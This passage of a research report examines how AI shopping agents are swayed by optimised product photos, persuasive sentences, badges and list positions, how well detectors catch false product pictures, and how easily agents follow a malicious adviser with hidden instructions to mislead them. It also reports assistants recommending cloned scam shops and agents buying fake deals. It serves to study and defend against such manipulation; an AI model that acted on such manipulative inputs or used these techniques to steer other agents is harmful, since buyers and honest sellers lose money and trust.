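These edits also worked on new product pictures when they were made into a recipe for each type of product. Models chose the original pictures 36% of the time and the pictures edited with the recipe 59% of the time. They chose pictures edited with the simple request for a more appealing image 56% of the time, which is not clearly different from 59%, so a seller can get most of the benefit from that one sentence.

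The models had only pictures and brief instructions, so the results are most relevant to an agent that shortlists flats or hotel rooms by their photographs. A price or customer rating would give an agent other reasons to choose and would probably weaken the effect.

### People like polished pictures too

The researchers also tested 154 people, who chose original pictures about 30% of the time and optimised ones 62% to 68% of the time, so people partly share this weakness. An agent that prefers the camera on the oak desk may be choosing as its owner would have, but the owner loses the chance to have a shopper that is less swayed by presentation than they are.

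People and models differed more in which polished pictures they chose. In head-to-head comparisons of the three optimisation methods, every model chose one method's pictures only 13% to 31% of the time. People chose that method's pictures about half the time and had no clear favourite. The human study was too small to detect slight differences, but it should have detected a gap as large as the models'. Some of what optimisation adds may therefore make models more likely to choose a picture without making it more attractive to people.

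Models can also overestimate how convincing a picture is. Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, used 562 images, each paired with a message it was meant to support. Human raters had clearly agreed on whether each image was persuasive. The models, including GPT-5, called too many of the images persuasive. Among images that people found unpersuasive, GPT-5's odds of calling one persuasive were about twice as high if it showed an object mentioned in the message.

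Judging whether a picture persuades others differs from shopping, but a purchasing agent could make a similar mistake by treating a photograph of a sensor as proof that the sensor is clean. Asking the models to reason step by step was not enough to fix the problem. Park and Kim had more success telling them to treat such cues as aids to interpret in context rather than as fixed evidence.

### Evening out the pictures

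Cherep and colleagues tested a remedy they call image normalisation. Before a model chooses, an image editor evens out properties that are irrelevant to the task, such as lighting, in both pictures. Three passes narrowed the gap between original and optimised pictures more than one pass did, but did not reliably remove it. Human choices shifted in a similar way. After normalisation, the models' choices also depended more often on the order of the pictures, perhaps because the models had less reason to prefer either one.

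One likely reason for the partial success is that the optimised pictures had built up edits over many rounds, and a few passes could undo only some of them. The editor also had no record of the real scene, so it couldn't tell, for example, whether a marble table in a hotel room belonged to the hotel or another editor had added it.

Normalising pictures carries a risk for a purchasing agent, because an editor that evens out the lighting might also smooth away a scratch. The agent could use the normalised pictures to compare offers and the originals to look for damage.

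### Where presentation becomes substance

Some of the edits in *Visual Persuasion* go beyond flattery and misrepresent the product. When the researchers turned their findings on houses into instructions for the editor, they said to keep the structure exactly unchanged but also suggested adding pools, pergolas and outdoor kitchens. A model that prefers a house because of an added pool is responding sensibly to false information.

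The researchers acknowledge that presentation and substance can be hard to separate. They allowed changes to attributes and minor amenities, some of which they accept could rationally make an option more attractive. They didn't measure how much of the effect came from these changes, so the results for houses and hotels combine the effects of flattery and false depiction. The product results separate the two better, since a kitchen background doesn't improve a saucepan, but some of those edits also changed a product's material or added a logo.

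One way to distinguish flattering images from misleading ones is to ask what the buyer would find missing on arrival. Someone who visits a house at noon won't complain that the sky isn't purple as it was in the photo, but will complain if there is no pool. California's disclosure law for property advertisements makes a similar distinction. The test is harder to apply when soft light hides a scratch on a used camera. The photo may be unedited, but the buyer still gets a worse camera than they expected.

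### What a true sentence is worth

Text allows a stricter test than pictures, because two sentences can state exactly the same fact. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two matched products and added a sentence to one. They raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price premium at that point measures what the sentence is worth to the seller. The study stipulated that every sentence was true. These are the results for headphones.

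| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (the rival has "1 out of 10 buyers returns it") | 22% | 8% | 0% |
| "Recommended by audio experts" | 20% | 2% | 14% |
| Best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 2% | 0% or less | 0% |
| Neutral factual sentence | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The first row is the clearest evidence that presentation alone can matter. Both sentences mean that a tenth of buyers return the product, but for GPT-4o the more positive wording offset a price difference of about $29 on a $130 pair of headphones. The same model showed no preference between a percentage and the equivalent fraction. An expert's recommendation or high sales can be real evidence of quality, so an agent may be right to pay more for a product that has either.

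Models also differ in how strongly they react to price. Claude Sonnet tended to choose the expert-endorsed product when prices were equal but switched after a small price increase, so its low figure doesn't mean the endorsement had no effect. Buecheler and colleagues could not estimate the monetary value of picture cues in the same way, because models that were shown images chose almost entirely by position.

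Wording mattered less when the facts stayed the same. Twelve truthful rewrites of one product's full description were worth between 2.3% and 8.0% of its price to GPT-4o. That gain is useful to a seller, but a buyer could lose more by overlooking a moderately cheaper offer.

### Badges, positions and descriptions

The marketplace controls some of the strongest influences on an agent. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built ACES, a mock marketplace that displays eight products in two rows. They randomised each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges, then estimated how each affected the agent's choice. The table applies their estimates to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

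| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Raise the average rating by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Cut the price by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

It is reasonable for an agent to respond to ratings, prices and perhaps a marketplace's endorsement, but not to a product's row, since the researchers assigned positions at random. Different models favored different columns, so no single layout would suit them all. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference, and the bias persisted when the agent received a plain list of product data instead of a web page.

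The researchers then had a second AI model rewrite one seller's product description. They gave it the competing products and their sales, and told it not to invent features. On average, the rewrite raised the product's share of purchases by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but a few had a large one. For instance, a mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1.

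Each test involved one rewrite by one seller, so the gains could grow or shrink if every seller kept rewriting. The experiment also can't show whether buyers were worse off. A seller might gain because the new description mentions a useful feature the old one left out, which would help the agent choose well.

A later ACES poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues features GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It describes the same general pattern: position effects that vary by model, a penalty for sponsored products, a large benefit from the marketplace's endorsement, and gains from AI-written descriptions.

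More recent work suggests position bias is manageable. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that moving a hotel from first to fifth in a list lowered its chance of being recommended by only 3.7 percentage points on average, though one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a first-place advantage of about 26 points. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models were set to reason less. An owner who chooses a lower reasoning setting to save money may therefore get an agent with more position bias.

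Developers can also measure such a bias and subtract it. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash on pictures of shelves where each product had a letter. The models favoured the letter A and the top of the image. In one test, the researchers painted the products grey so that only letters and positions could guide the choice. Qwen3.8-Flash chose the first letter 45.3% of the time, and a correction reduced this to 13.9%, close to the 9.0% expected if it had favoured no product. The same approach might work for golden light or a kitchen background, but these are harder to isolate than a letter.

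### When being easily led helps the buyer

A large response to a nudge is not always a mistake. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80,000 trials with 17 models on a simulated shopping site. People's choices shifted by 4 to 10 percentage points in response to product order, ratings, prices and sales messages, while some models' choices shifted by more than 90. But in the main trials, the owner had stated no preferences. A model that always picks the cheaper of two equally good products would show a very large price effect while serving most owners well.

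In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had older models play a game in which they chose between baskets of hidden prizes and could pay to look inside. When the game offered a default basket, the models were more likely than people to accept it. The default raised GPT-4o mini's average score from about 143 points to 180 because the researchers had chosen one that was usually good. A seller would choose the default that earned it the most money, and a model that accepted that default just as readily would cost its owner money.

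### Is flattery adversarial?

"Adversarial" poorly describes most sellers who flatter their products. Someone selling an excellent camera can benefit from photographing it in better light without misleading anyone. Cherep, Ma and colleagues write that the sales messages they tested "are not designed to attack an agent, but to influence it". Buecheler and colleagues likewise treat truthfulness as the ethical limit.

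Agents should still apply the adversarial rule to polished presentation. A careful photograph may once have suggested a careful owner, but it now says little about the owner because someone selling a scratched camera can get the same flattering light with one request to an AI image editor.

The agent loses useful information if it extends the rule from a listing's style to its contents. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" is flattering, but it is also useful if the marketplace's records confirm it. The agent should convert it to a 10% return rate and compare that with the rival product's return rate. Supporters of the adversarial reading need a way to ignore a listing's style without discarding its facts. Attractive photographs are also no reason to doubt a seller's other claims, since honest and dishonest sellers both use them.

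Discounting in proportion to motive has a different problem. Every seller in a search result wants to make the sale, so motive alone gives the agent little reason to discount one attractive picture more than another. An agent could estimate every seller's honesty perfectly and still prefer the camera on the oak desk. The correction has to address the model's own bias toward attractive pictures, and an instruction may not be enough, since telling models to "ignore position" failed. Measuring each model's biases, as Kim and colleagues did for letters and positions, is more promising, but developers would need to repeat the measurements whenever the model changed.

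Institutions can help most where the marketplace controls the presentation. The marketplace could require one plain photograph of every item, randomize the order of equally relevant offers and give agents return rates in a standard form. Content credentials could show that an image editor had added a background. A seller who adds a pool to a photograph can be held liable, but liability is a poor tool against a photograph with an attractive sunset. One drawback of relying on marketplaces is that they sell prominent positions and award the badges that strongly influence agents.

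We lack evidence on how much money flattering presentation costs buyers. Researchers could buy pairs of used products, have an expert grade them, and offer them to current agents with prices, ratings and a clear request from the agent's owner. The worse offer would have plain photographs in half the trials and attractive photographs, which the expert had confirmed were accurate, in the other half. The researchers would compare how much value the owner lost in each case, and run the same test on people.

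If attractive photographs cost owners only 1% or 2% of the price, ordinary discounting could handle the flattery. But if agents regularly passed up a clearly better camera for one with a prettier picture, developers would have good reason to keep photographs out of the ranking and use them only to check specific facts, such as whether the sensor is scratched.

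## Can false product pictures be detected?

An agent that uses photographs only to check facts must still determine whether they show the product being sold. In many documented cases they did not, and buyers found out only when the parcel arrived.

### Clothes, mugs and impossible flowers

Science Feedback's *What you see is (not) what you get* describes 16 accounts on Vinted, a marketplace for second-hand clothes, that appeared to use AI-generated photographs. A sample of the clothes closely resembled new items from the fast-fashion sellers Shein and Temu but cost roughly two to five times as much. Buyers complained that the fabric, cut and details differed from the pictures. Some accounts had more than a hundred reviews. When Science Feedback reported a few listings, Vinted hid one and later restored it, and another user bought the item.

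Other shoppers ordered mugs that seemed to be carved from amethyst and rose quartz but received mugs that looked little like the pictures. Bellingcat's *Don't Get Scammed! Tips For Spotting AI-Generated Fake Products Online* describes listings for the mugs on independent Facebook pages and on Amazon. Some listings used phrases such as "crystal-like", which gave the seller an excuse. The guide also describes a cat-shaped "stained glass" lamp on sale for under $23, although simpler glass lamps cost at least $100, and some buyers received painted plastic.

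404 Media's *Scammers Sell Seeds for Exotic AI-Generated Flowers That Don’t Exist* reports that sellers on eBay, Amazon and Etsy advertise seeds with AI-made pictures of plants shaped like birds, butterflies and cats' heads. The scam is older than image generators. The Center for the Study of World Religions' *Fighting a new invasive species* (2025) notes that sellers have offered impossible plants on the same sites for over a decade, often with thousands of recorded sales. The gardening magazine Sunset found that one picture of a purple rose was a flipped and recoloured photograph of a real variety, "Osiria". The seller has usually gone by the time a buyer's seeds flower.

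Some sellers invent the person behind the product. *Visual investigation* (Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) identified dozens of online retailers that used AI images and videos to pose as struggling craftspeople. George's Caps, Henry's Caps and Walter's Caps all told of a retiring cap maker with stock to clear. One customer added a tip to his order, then learned that his "handmade" caps were coming from China. Four nearly identical videos showed different men reciting the same script in what seemed to be the same garage.

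Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* describes seven similar accounts, whose videos had hundreds of thousands of views. It also reports that British buyers lost a record £118.1 million to purchase scams in 2025. That figure covers goods that never arrived or differed greatly from what buyers expected, whether or not the seller used AI.

### Copied shops

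Some fraudsters copy an entire shop. McCarty Carino (2026) reports in *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers* that the security company Netcraft counted 100,000 AI-generated websites impersonating almost 200 brands. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports that by 15 November 2026 the data company Spokeo had found 65 shops imitating 60 brands, using the brands' logos, descriptions and product images.

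National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* reports that AI assistants recommended clones of British retailers, including the shoe brand Russell & Bromley. The clones took payment for goods that never arrived, and AI recommendations brought them hundreds of visitors a day. National Trading Standards blames criminals who plant documents in the models' training data. The research it cites suggests this kind of attack is possible, but the assistants may have found the clones through a web search.

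In September 2026 the brand-protection company Podqi asked three assistants where to buy 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that contained a risky site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. Risky sites include abandoned web addresses that a fraudster could take over and sellers of suspected counterfeits. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the overall share fell from 12% to 7% between the study's two rounds. Focal News gives a higher figure from Podqi, over 18%, for answers that drew on a "fake, infringing or invalid website", which may be a broader category.

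CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) warned that agents often can't tell copied shops from real ones. Models differ a lot in how often they accept fakes. Manic's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (2026) reports that nine models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time across 6,156 shopping runs. Claude Opus was the only one that never did. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes a test in which researchers placed an invented company among five real ones in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended it in at least 94% of runs, and only Claude Fable 5 consistently left it out as unverifiable.

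### How detectors work

Most detectors score each image on how likely it is to be AI-made and flag those that score above a threshold. They differ in which signs of AI generation they look for.

Artifact-based detectors look for faint statistical patterns in the pixels, such as the traces a particular generator leaves or the noise of a camera's sensor. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) explains that JPEG compression, resizing and cropping often destroy these patterns. Compression saves space by discarding fine detail that viewers won't miss, including these patterns. So the re-saving on upload that strips content credentials can also remove this evidence.

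Other detectors use the representations that a vision-language model's image encoder produces, and learn which ones tend to come from AI-made pictures. Compression affects these detectors less, because the representations depend less on individual pixels. Detectors of either kind can be less accurate on pictures from a generator that did not exist when they were trained, a problem that *AI-GenBench* (2025) treats as the main challenge in the field.

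An agent can also ask a general-purpose vision-language model whether a picture is real, and the model can use general knowledge about the world to judge. For example, Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire in question.

### From clean test images to real fakes

Detectors can be very accurate on clean images. The detector in *SSAFE* (2026) correctly identified 98.3% of real photographs from recent smartphones and stock-photo sites, and at least 98% of the images from four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion. But *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) had already questioned whether accuracies above 95% would hold up on degraded images from unknown sources.

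The Hollywood sign example comes from a harder test. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

| System | AI images caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (average of 10) | 28% | 12% |
| Vision-language models specialised in forensics (average of 6) | 39% | 18% |
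| General-purpose vision-language models (average of 8) | 52% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (best overall) | 60% | 2% |

One forensic model caught 66.5% of the AI images but also flagged almost half of the real photographs. The visual detector that did best on earlier benchmarks had averaged 95% across eight of them, with accuracy on real and AI images weighted equally. Here it scored 61%, where guessing would score 50%. At least three quarters of the systems missed the same 222 AI images, 37% of the total.

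The general-purpose models did best, but they relied on clues around the picture, such as watermarks, which a dishonest seller can crop out in seconds. On 126 images with captions, watermarks or other surroundings, cropping these away lowered the share they detected by 13 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 62% to 34%.

Small edits were especially hard to catch. Yu and colleagues found the original photographs for 20 edited images, and in 17 of these pairs most systems accepted both versions. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles to make it look as if a fire hazard had been cleared, and no system told the versions apart. A seller who erased a scratch from a picture of a camera's sensor would change even less of the image.

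These results may understate what a current agent could do, because the models saw only the picture and had little or no time to reason. They may also overstate it, because some models may have been trained on these well-known fakes. Only 17% of the AI images concerned commerce and everyday life, and the main results do not separate them from news pictures. Product pictures could well be harder, since training data may help a model check a picture of the Hollywood sign but can't show it what a stranger's used camera looks like.

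Asking the agent's owner to look at the picture is unlikely to help much. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people tried to tell real photographs from AI-made ones in a deliberately difficult set and were right 54% of the time.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Even a far more accurate detector would raise many false alarms if most listings were honest. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of 10,000 listings have false pictures, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 180 listings and wrongly flag 490.

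| | False pictures | Accurate pictures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, or about 27%, are correct. A flag is strong evidence, because it is 18 times as likely for a false picture as for an accurate one, but only 2% of the listings have false pictures. If 20% did, the same detector's flags would be correct about 82% of the time. An agent should therefore be more suspicious of a flagged picture from a throwaway account than of one from an established shop.

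At the rates Yu and colleagues measured, Gemini 3.8 Flash would correctly flag 120 of the 200 false pictures in the 10,000 listings and miss the other 80. It would also raise about 154 false alarms, so about 44% of its flags would be right.

Whether an agent should skip flagged listings depends on what other listings are available. In the original example, skipping them avoids nine in ten false pictures but also removes 5% of the honest offers. Someone buying common headphones would hardly notice the loss, but someone looking for a rare camera might. The 490 honest sellers whose listings are flagged fare worse than the buyer, especially if most buyers' agents use the same detector and so skip the same listings.

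### "AI-made" and "false" are different properties

The example requires a detector for false pictures. Existing detectors are designed to identify AI-made pictures, but those can be accurate, and a false picture can be made without AI.

| | Accurate | False |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made or AI-edited | A real saucepan in a generated kitchen | A crystal mug that the seller can't supply |
| Ordinary photograph | The seller's own picture of the camera on sale | A brand's picture on a cloned shop, or a picture of someone else's camera |

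Honest sellers have good reasons to use AI, such as saving the cost of a photographer. *CommerceGen-Studio* (2026) describes a system that makes main images for ordinary shop listings, with a test of 400 cases from live search results. A judge model checks whether the product's identity, structure, colour and key attributes in each generated image match a reference picture. This is much closer to what a buyer needs to know than whether AI was involved, but it requires a reliable reference. An agent buying new headphones could use the manufacturer's pictures, but no such reference exists for a used camera.

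Dishonest sellers can also deceive buyers without AI. ConsumerAffairs' *Fake 'Amazon' sites are exploding before Black Friday* notes that scam sites use product photographs and reviews stolen from legitimate listings. An AI-image detector would probably not flag those photographs, because they are real, and content credentials would not expose them either.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of honest sellers use AI to make accurate pictures, while half of the dishonest sellers use AI and the other half steal real photographs. Among the same 10,000 listings, a detector that recognised AI-made images perfectly would flag 2,940 honest sellers and 100 dishonest ones. Only about 3% of the flagged pictures would be false, which is barely better than picking listings at random, and the detector would miss all 100 stolen photographs. If honest sellers used AI as often as dishonest ones,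 a flagged listing would be no more likely than any other to have a false picture.

### Contradictions and reused pictures

Some suspicious pictures on Vinted were made to look like photographs taken in a mirror, but the Apple logo on the phone was not reversed. Such a mistake shows only that the picture is artificial, and generators will probably stop making it. An agent can do better by looking for signs that the offer itself doesn't make sense.

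Contradictions about the product are more useful. Bellingcat describes an eBay listing for animal ornaments that looked solid in the pictures but were two-dimensional according to the title. A listing for a crochet pattern showed several toy cows that could not all have come from one pattern. Another listing showed a mug that seemed to glow from within but did not mention a battery. These clues concern what the buyer will receive, so they remain useful however good image generators become. Agents also have an advantage over people here because they can read the whole description, including disclosures that sellers bury there expecting shoppers to miss them.

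Reused images are another clue, and a reverse image search can find some of them. The consumer group Which? discovered that the faces of supposed reviewers on one shop's website appeared elsewhere under other names. For product photographs, a match is stronger evidence of deception when the item is used than when it is new. Dozens of honest shops may use the manufacturer's photograph of the same new headphones, but someone who claims to be selling their own used camera has no good reason to show a picture from another person's listing.

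Some patterns are visible only across many sellers. Four of the Vinted accounts claimed to belong to a brother and sister, and the three retiring cap makers all made much the same pitch. An agent that sees one listing would miss this, but a marketplace or social network could easily notice it. These platforms have a mixed record of acting on such evidence. TikTok removed the accounts that Which? reported and YouTube labelled some of the videos as AI-generated, but all 16 Vinted accounts were still online when Science Feedback published its findings.

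### What a passed check is worth

Suppose again that the used camera has an 80% chance of having a clean sensor. Suppose also that every seller with a scratched sensor posts a false picture of a clean one, half by generating it and half by stealing a real photograph, while sellers with clean sensors post their own photographs. If the agent's detector performs as Gemini 3.8 Flash did, a picture that passes the check raises the probability of a clean sensor only to about 85%. A new photograph that included a handwritten code raised the probability to almost 99%.

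For photographs, this favours the adversarial reading over ordinary trust. An agent should give a picture little credit for looking real or for getting past a detector, but it should not treat AI-made pictures as proof of dishonesty. The second position's method is better here. The agent combines a detector's flag with the seller's record and incentives, and gives the flag little weight where honest sellers commonly use AI.

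Marketplaces are best placed to spot reused pictures, but this supports the third position less than it might seem to, because marketplaces also rely on photographs when buyers complain, and buyers can fake those too. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) describes customers who used AI to add cracks to photographs of shoes and mould to photographs of durians so that they could get refunds without returning the goods. A marketplace that responds by demanding more proof makes refunds harder for honest buyers to get.

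The most useful missing measurement is how often product pictures are false, whatever tool produced them. Researchers could buy a random sample of items from several marketplaces and compare what arrived with what the listing showed, much as Jin and Kato did with baseball cards. That would replace the 2% assumed above with a measured rate for each marketplace and type of product. Researchers could also run current agents on the same listings to measure how many false pictures, including stolen photographs, they catch and how many honest sellers they reject. Marketplaces could roughly estimate the rate of false pictures from their returns data, if they can separate returns caused by misleading pictures from those involving changed minds or faked damage.

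## Do agents discount what interested sellers tell them?

An agent that can't tell whether a picture is false can still consider what the seller gains from being believed. The second position depends on agents doing this reliably. Experiments suggest that language models can reason well about motives when someone states them explicitly, but often fail to apply that reasoning to ordinary sales material.

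### Advice and a spied answer

Wu and colleagues first tested whether models treat a message meant to influence them differently from information they come across by accident. They adapted a game in which two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate the difference between the number of blue and yellow ones. The first player gets easy pictures, and the second gets hard ones with the same answers. The second player makes a guess, then sees a number from the first player and can revise the guess. This number is either deliberate advice or the first player's real answer, which the second player has "spied".

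GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, moved less towards the first player's answer when it was given as advice than when it was spied on. They also moved more when the players shared a reward than when they competed for one. When prompted to reason step by step, the models moved more than 60% of the way towards the first player's number in three of four cases, compared with 34% to 37% for people. The larger shift may have been sensible, since the first player had easier pictures. Still, it suggests that making an agent think longer about a seller's claim won't necessarily make it more sceptical.

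### Sixteen advisers and a correlation

The second experiment reused the human study of recommendations for a credit card, a house and a prescription, with four advisers and four levels of incentive. A language model rated how good the recommended option was for each of the 16 combinations of adviser and incentive. In separate conversations, it rated how much it trusted each adviser and how attractive each incentive would be to the advisers.

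Wu and colleagues put the trust and incentive ratings into the formula for an ideal vigilant listener to calculate how the language model should have rated each option, given its own views of the adviser. They then calculated the correlation between these predictions and the model's actual ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

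| Language model | Correlation with ideal listener | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (small) | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B (small) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
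| Gemma 3-4B (small) | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The four large non-reasoning models did best. The reasoning models, which work through a long series of steps before answering, did worse, especially when advising a user. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the ideal listener was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself, but −0.14 when it was helping someone else who had received it. A purchasing agent is always in the second role. All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current reasoning models may not share this weakness.

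A high correlation does not show that an agent discounts by the right amount. Suppose the claims of three camera sellers deserve 50%, 70% and 90% confidence, and an agent gives them 80%, 88% and 96%. The correlation is 1, because the agent's confidence rises by 8 points each time the deserved confidence rises by 20. But if a camera is worth $900 when it is as described and $200 when it isn't, the agent would value the first seller's camera at $760, although it is worth $550 on average. The comparison with the ideal listener also takes the model's own trust ratings as given, so an agent that trusted a fraudster and acted accordingly would count as consistent.

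### Three hundred real advertisements

In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues removed the brand names from transcripts of 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos, for products such as NordVPN and AG1 nutrition. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then rated each product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal.

The correlations with the ideal listener now ranged from −0.01 to 0.19, depending on the model and the style of prompt. The researchers then added a sentence telling the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product and pay attention to its intentions and incentives. This raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31, and the improvement was statistically significant in eight of twelve comparisons. Even at 0.31, the ideal listener's predictions account for only about a tenth of the variation in the product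 ratings.

Longer advertisements seemed to distract the models. In one version of the GPT-4o test with the added sentence, the correlation was 0.39 on the shortest quarter of transcripts and almost exactly 0 on the longest. Agents that read product descriptions of up to 5,000 characters may have the same problem.

A change in design may explain part of the drop between the second and third experiments. In the second, a model judged all 16 advisers in one conversation, which made the differences in motive easy to notice. In the third, it judged each advertisement separately. This is closer to real shopping, where an agent reading a single listing has no selfish stranger or generous friend to compare the seller with.

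The low correlations show that the models' opinions of the products had little to do with their opinions of the people selling them. They don't show that the models believed the advertisements, because the transcripts also described the products, and a model could reasonably rate one product above another for having more useful features. Wu and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the models were responding to signs of the speaker's competence, which the formula leaves out. Nobody tested the products, so the experiment also can't show whether the models overrated them.

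### Slow to suspect a bad motive

Models may also underestimate bad motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) examined how models explain a doctor's decision to report a colleague for billing an insurer for services never provided. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and Google's Gemma 4 12B all rated the whistleblower as less self-interested and less eager to harm the colleague than people did.

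People explained in their own words why an insurance employee in a similar story had acted as he did. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues, compared with 1% or less of Gemma's. When the story included an added sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned that kind of motive in 55% to 93% of its answers. An irrelevant sentence of the same length, about moving an armchair, had little effect.

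The researchers also checked whether Gemma's internal activity showed suspicions that its answers left out. They trained simple detectors to recognise each motive in that activity, then applied them just before the model answered. The detectors found little sign of self-interest or malice, so the model did not appear to be withholding suspicions. Telling such a model why someone might lie would therefore probably help more than asking it to be frank.

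The whistleblower finding may not fully apply to sellers, because the desire to make a sale is more obvious than a private grudge. People are also an imperfect standard, since they may be too cynical about whistleblowers. But the finding fits the YouTube results, in which pointing to the channel's incentives also helped. An agent may know that sellers profit from sales and still not consider, unless prompted, why this seller photographed only one side of the camera.

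### Judgment that agents don't use

*Under the Influence*, from October 2026, tested newer models on decisions with clear right and wrong answers. In ten shopping tasks, an agent compared four listings for the same item and had to choose the best deal that wasn't a scam. The listings came from Facebook Marketplace and Kijiji, and the scams were real listings that the platforms later removed. Agents also looked for a safe download among dangerous websites and chose code to repair a security flaw.

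A second AI model, GPT-5, acted as an outside adviser. It knew the right answer and had hidden instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it. The six agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Without advice, each averaged a success rate of 67% to 74%. Malicious advice lowered their success rate in the shopping tasks by an average of 46 percentage points.

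The agents could often recognise bad advice when asked. They estimated the value of following each suggestion on a scale from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal), giving malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice an average of 0.54. The researchers conclude that the agents failed because they trusted the adviser too readily, not because they couldn't evaluate the advice.

They tried two remedies. The first warned the agent that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and told the agent to follow it only if the agent believed it was correct. The second, which they call a vigilance harness, splits the decision into separate queries. One extracts the action the adviser recommends, another estimates that action's value without seeing the adviser's argument, and a third chooses an action without any advice. A formula then weighs the adviser's estimated usefulness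 against the agent's own ability.

The table shows how advice changed the success rate, averaged over all three types of task and compared with having no adviser.

| Safeguard | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | −40.6 points | +19.9 points |
| Warning | −22.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Vigilance harness | −4.2 points | +2.7 points |
| Ignoring all advice | 0 | 0 |

The warning prevented less than half of the damage from malicious advice and lost most of the benefit of helpful advice. If all mistakes are equally bad, the warning is never the best option in the table. An agent with no safeguard does best when fewer than about a third of advisers are malicious. The harness is slightly better in a narrow range above that, and ignoring all advice is best when the share of malicious advisers is higher still.

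The harness performed much like ignoring the adviser, and its formula helps explain why. The adviser starts with a usefulness score of 0.5, which becomes 0.5 + 0.25 × *v*² after one suggestion with a positive estimated value *v*. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time on its own, the harness follows a suggestion it disagrees with only when the score exceeds 0.7, which requires a *v* of about 0.9. The average *v* for helpful advice was 0.54, so the harness would usually reject it when making only one decision, as in the shopping tasks.

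That is a reasonable policy towards a stranger's advice when the agent can do well without it. A purchasing agent can't treat a seller's description that way, because the description may be most of what it knows about, say, a used camera. The adviser in the study had no visible stake in the sale, so the study shows that agents are too easily led, but not how much they would discount the same words from a seller.

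### Warnings and rules at the checkout

*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* compared a vague safety prompt, which mentioned "websites that may not be trustworthy", with a detailed one, which told the agent to distrust advertisements and pop-ups, avoid links that led off the site, and check the basket and the total before paying. Each agent attempted 45 shopping tasks under each of seven deceptive designs with each prompt, or 630 cases in total.

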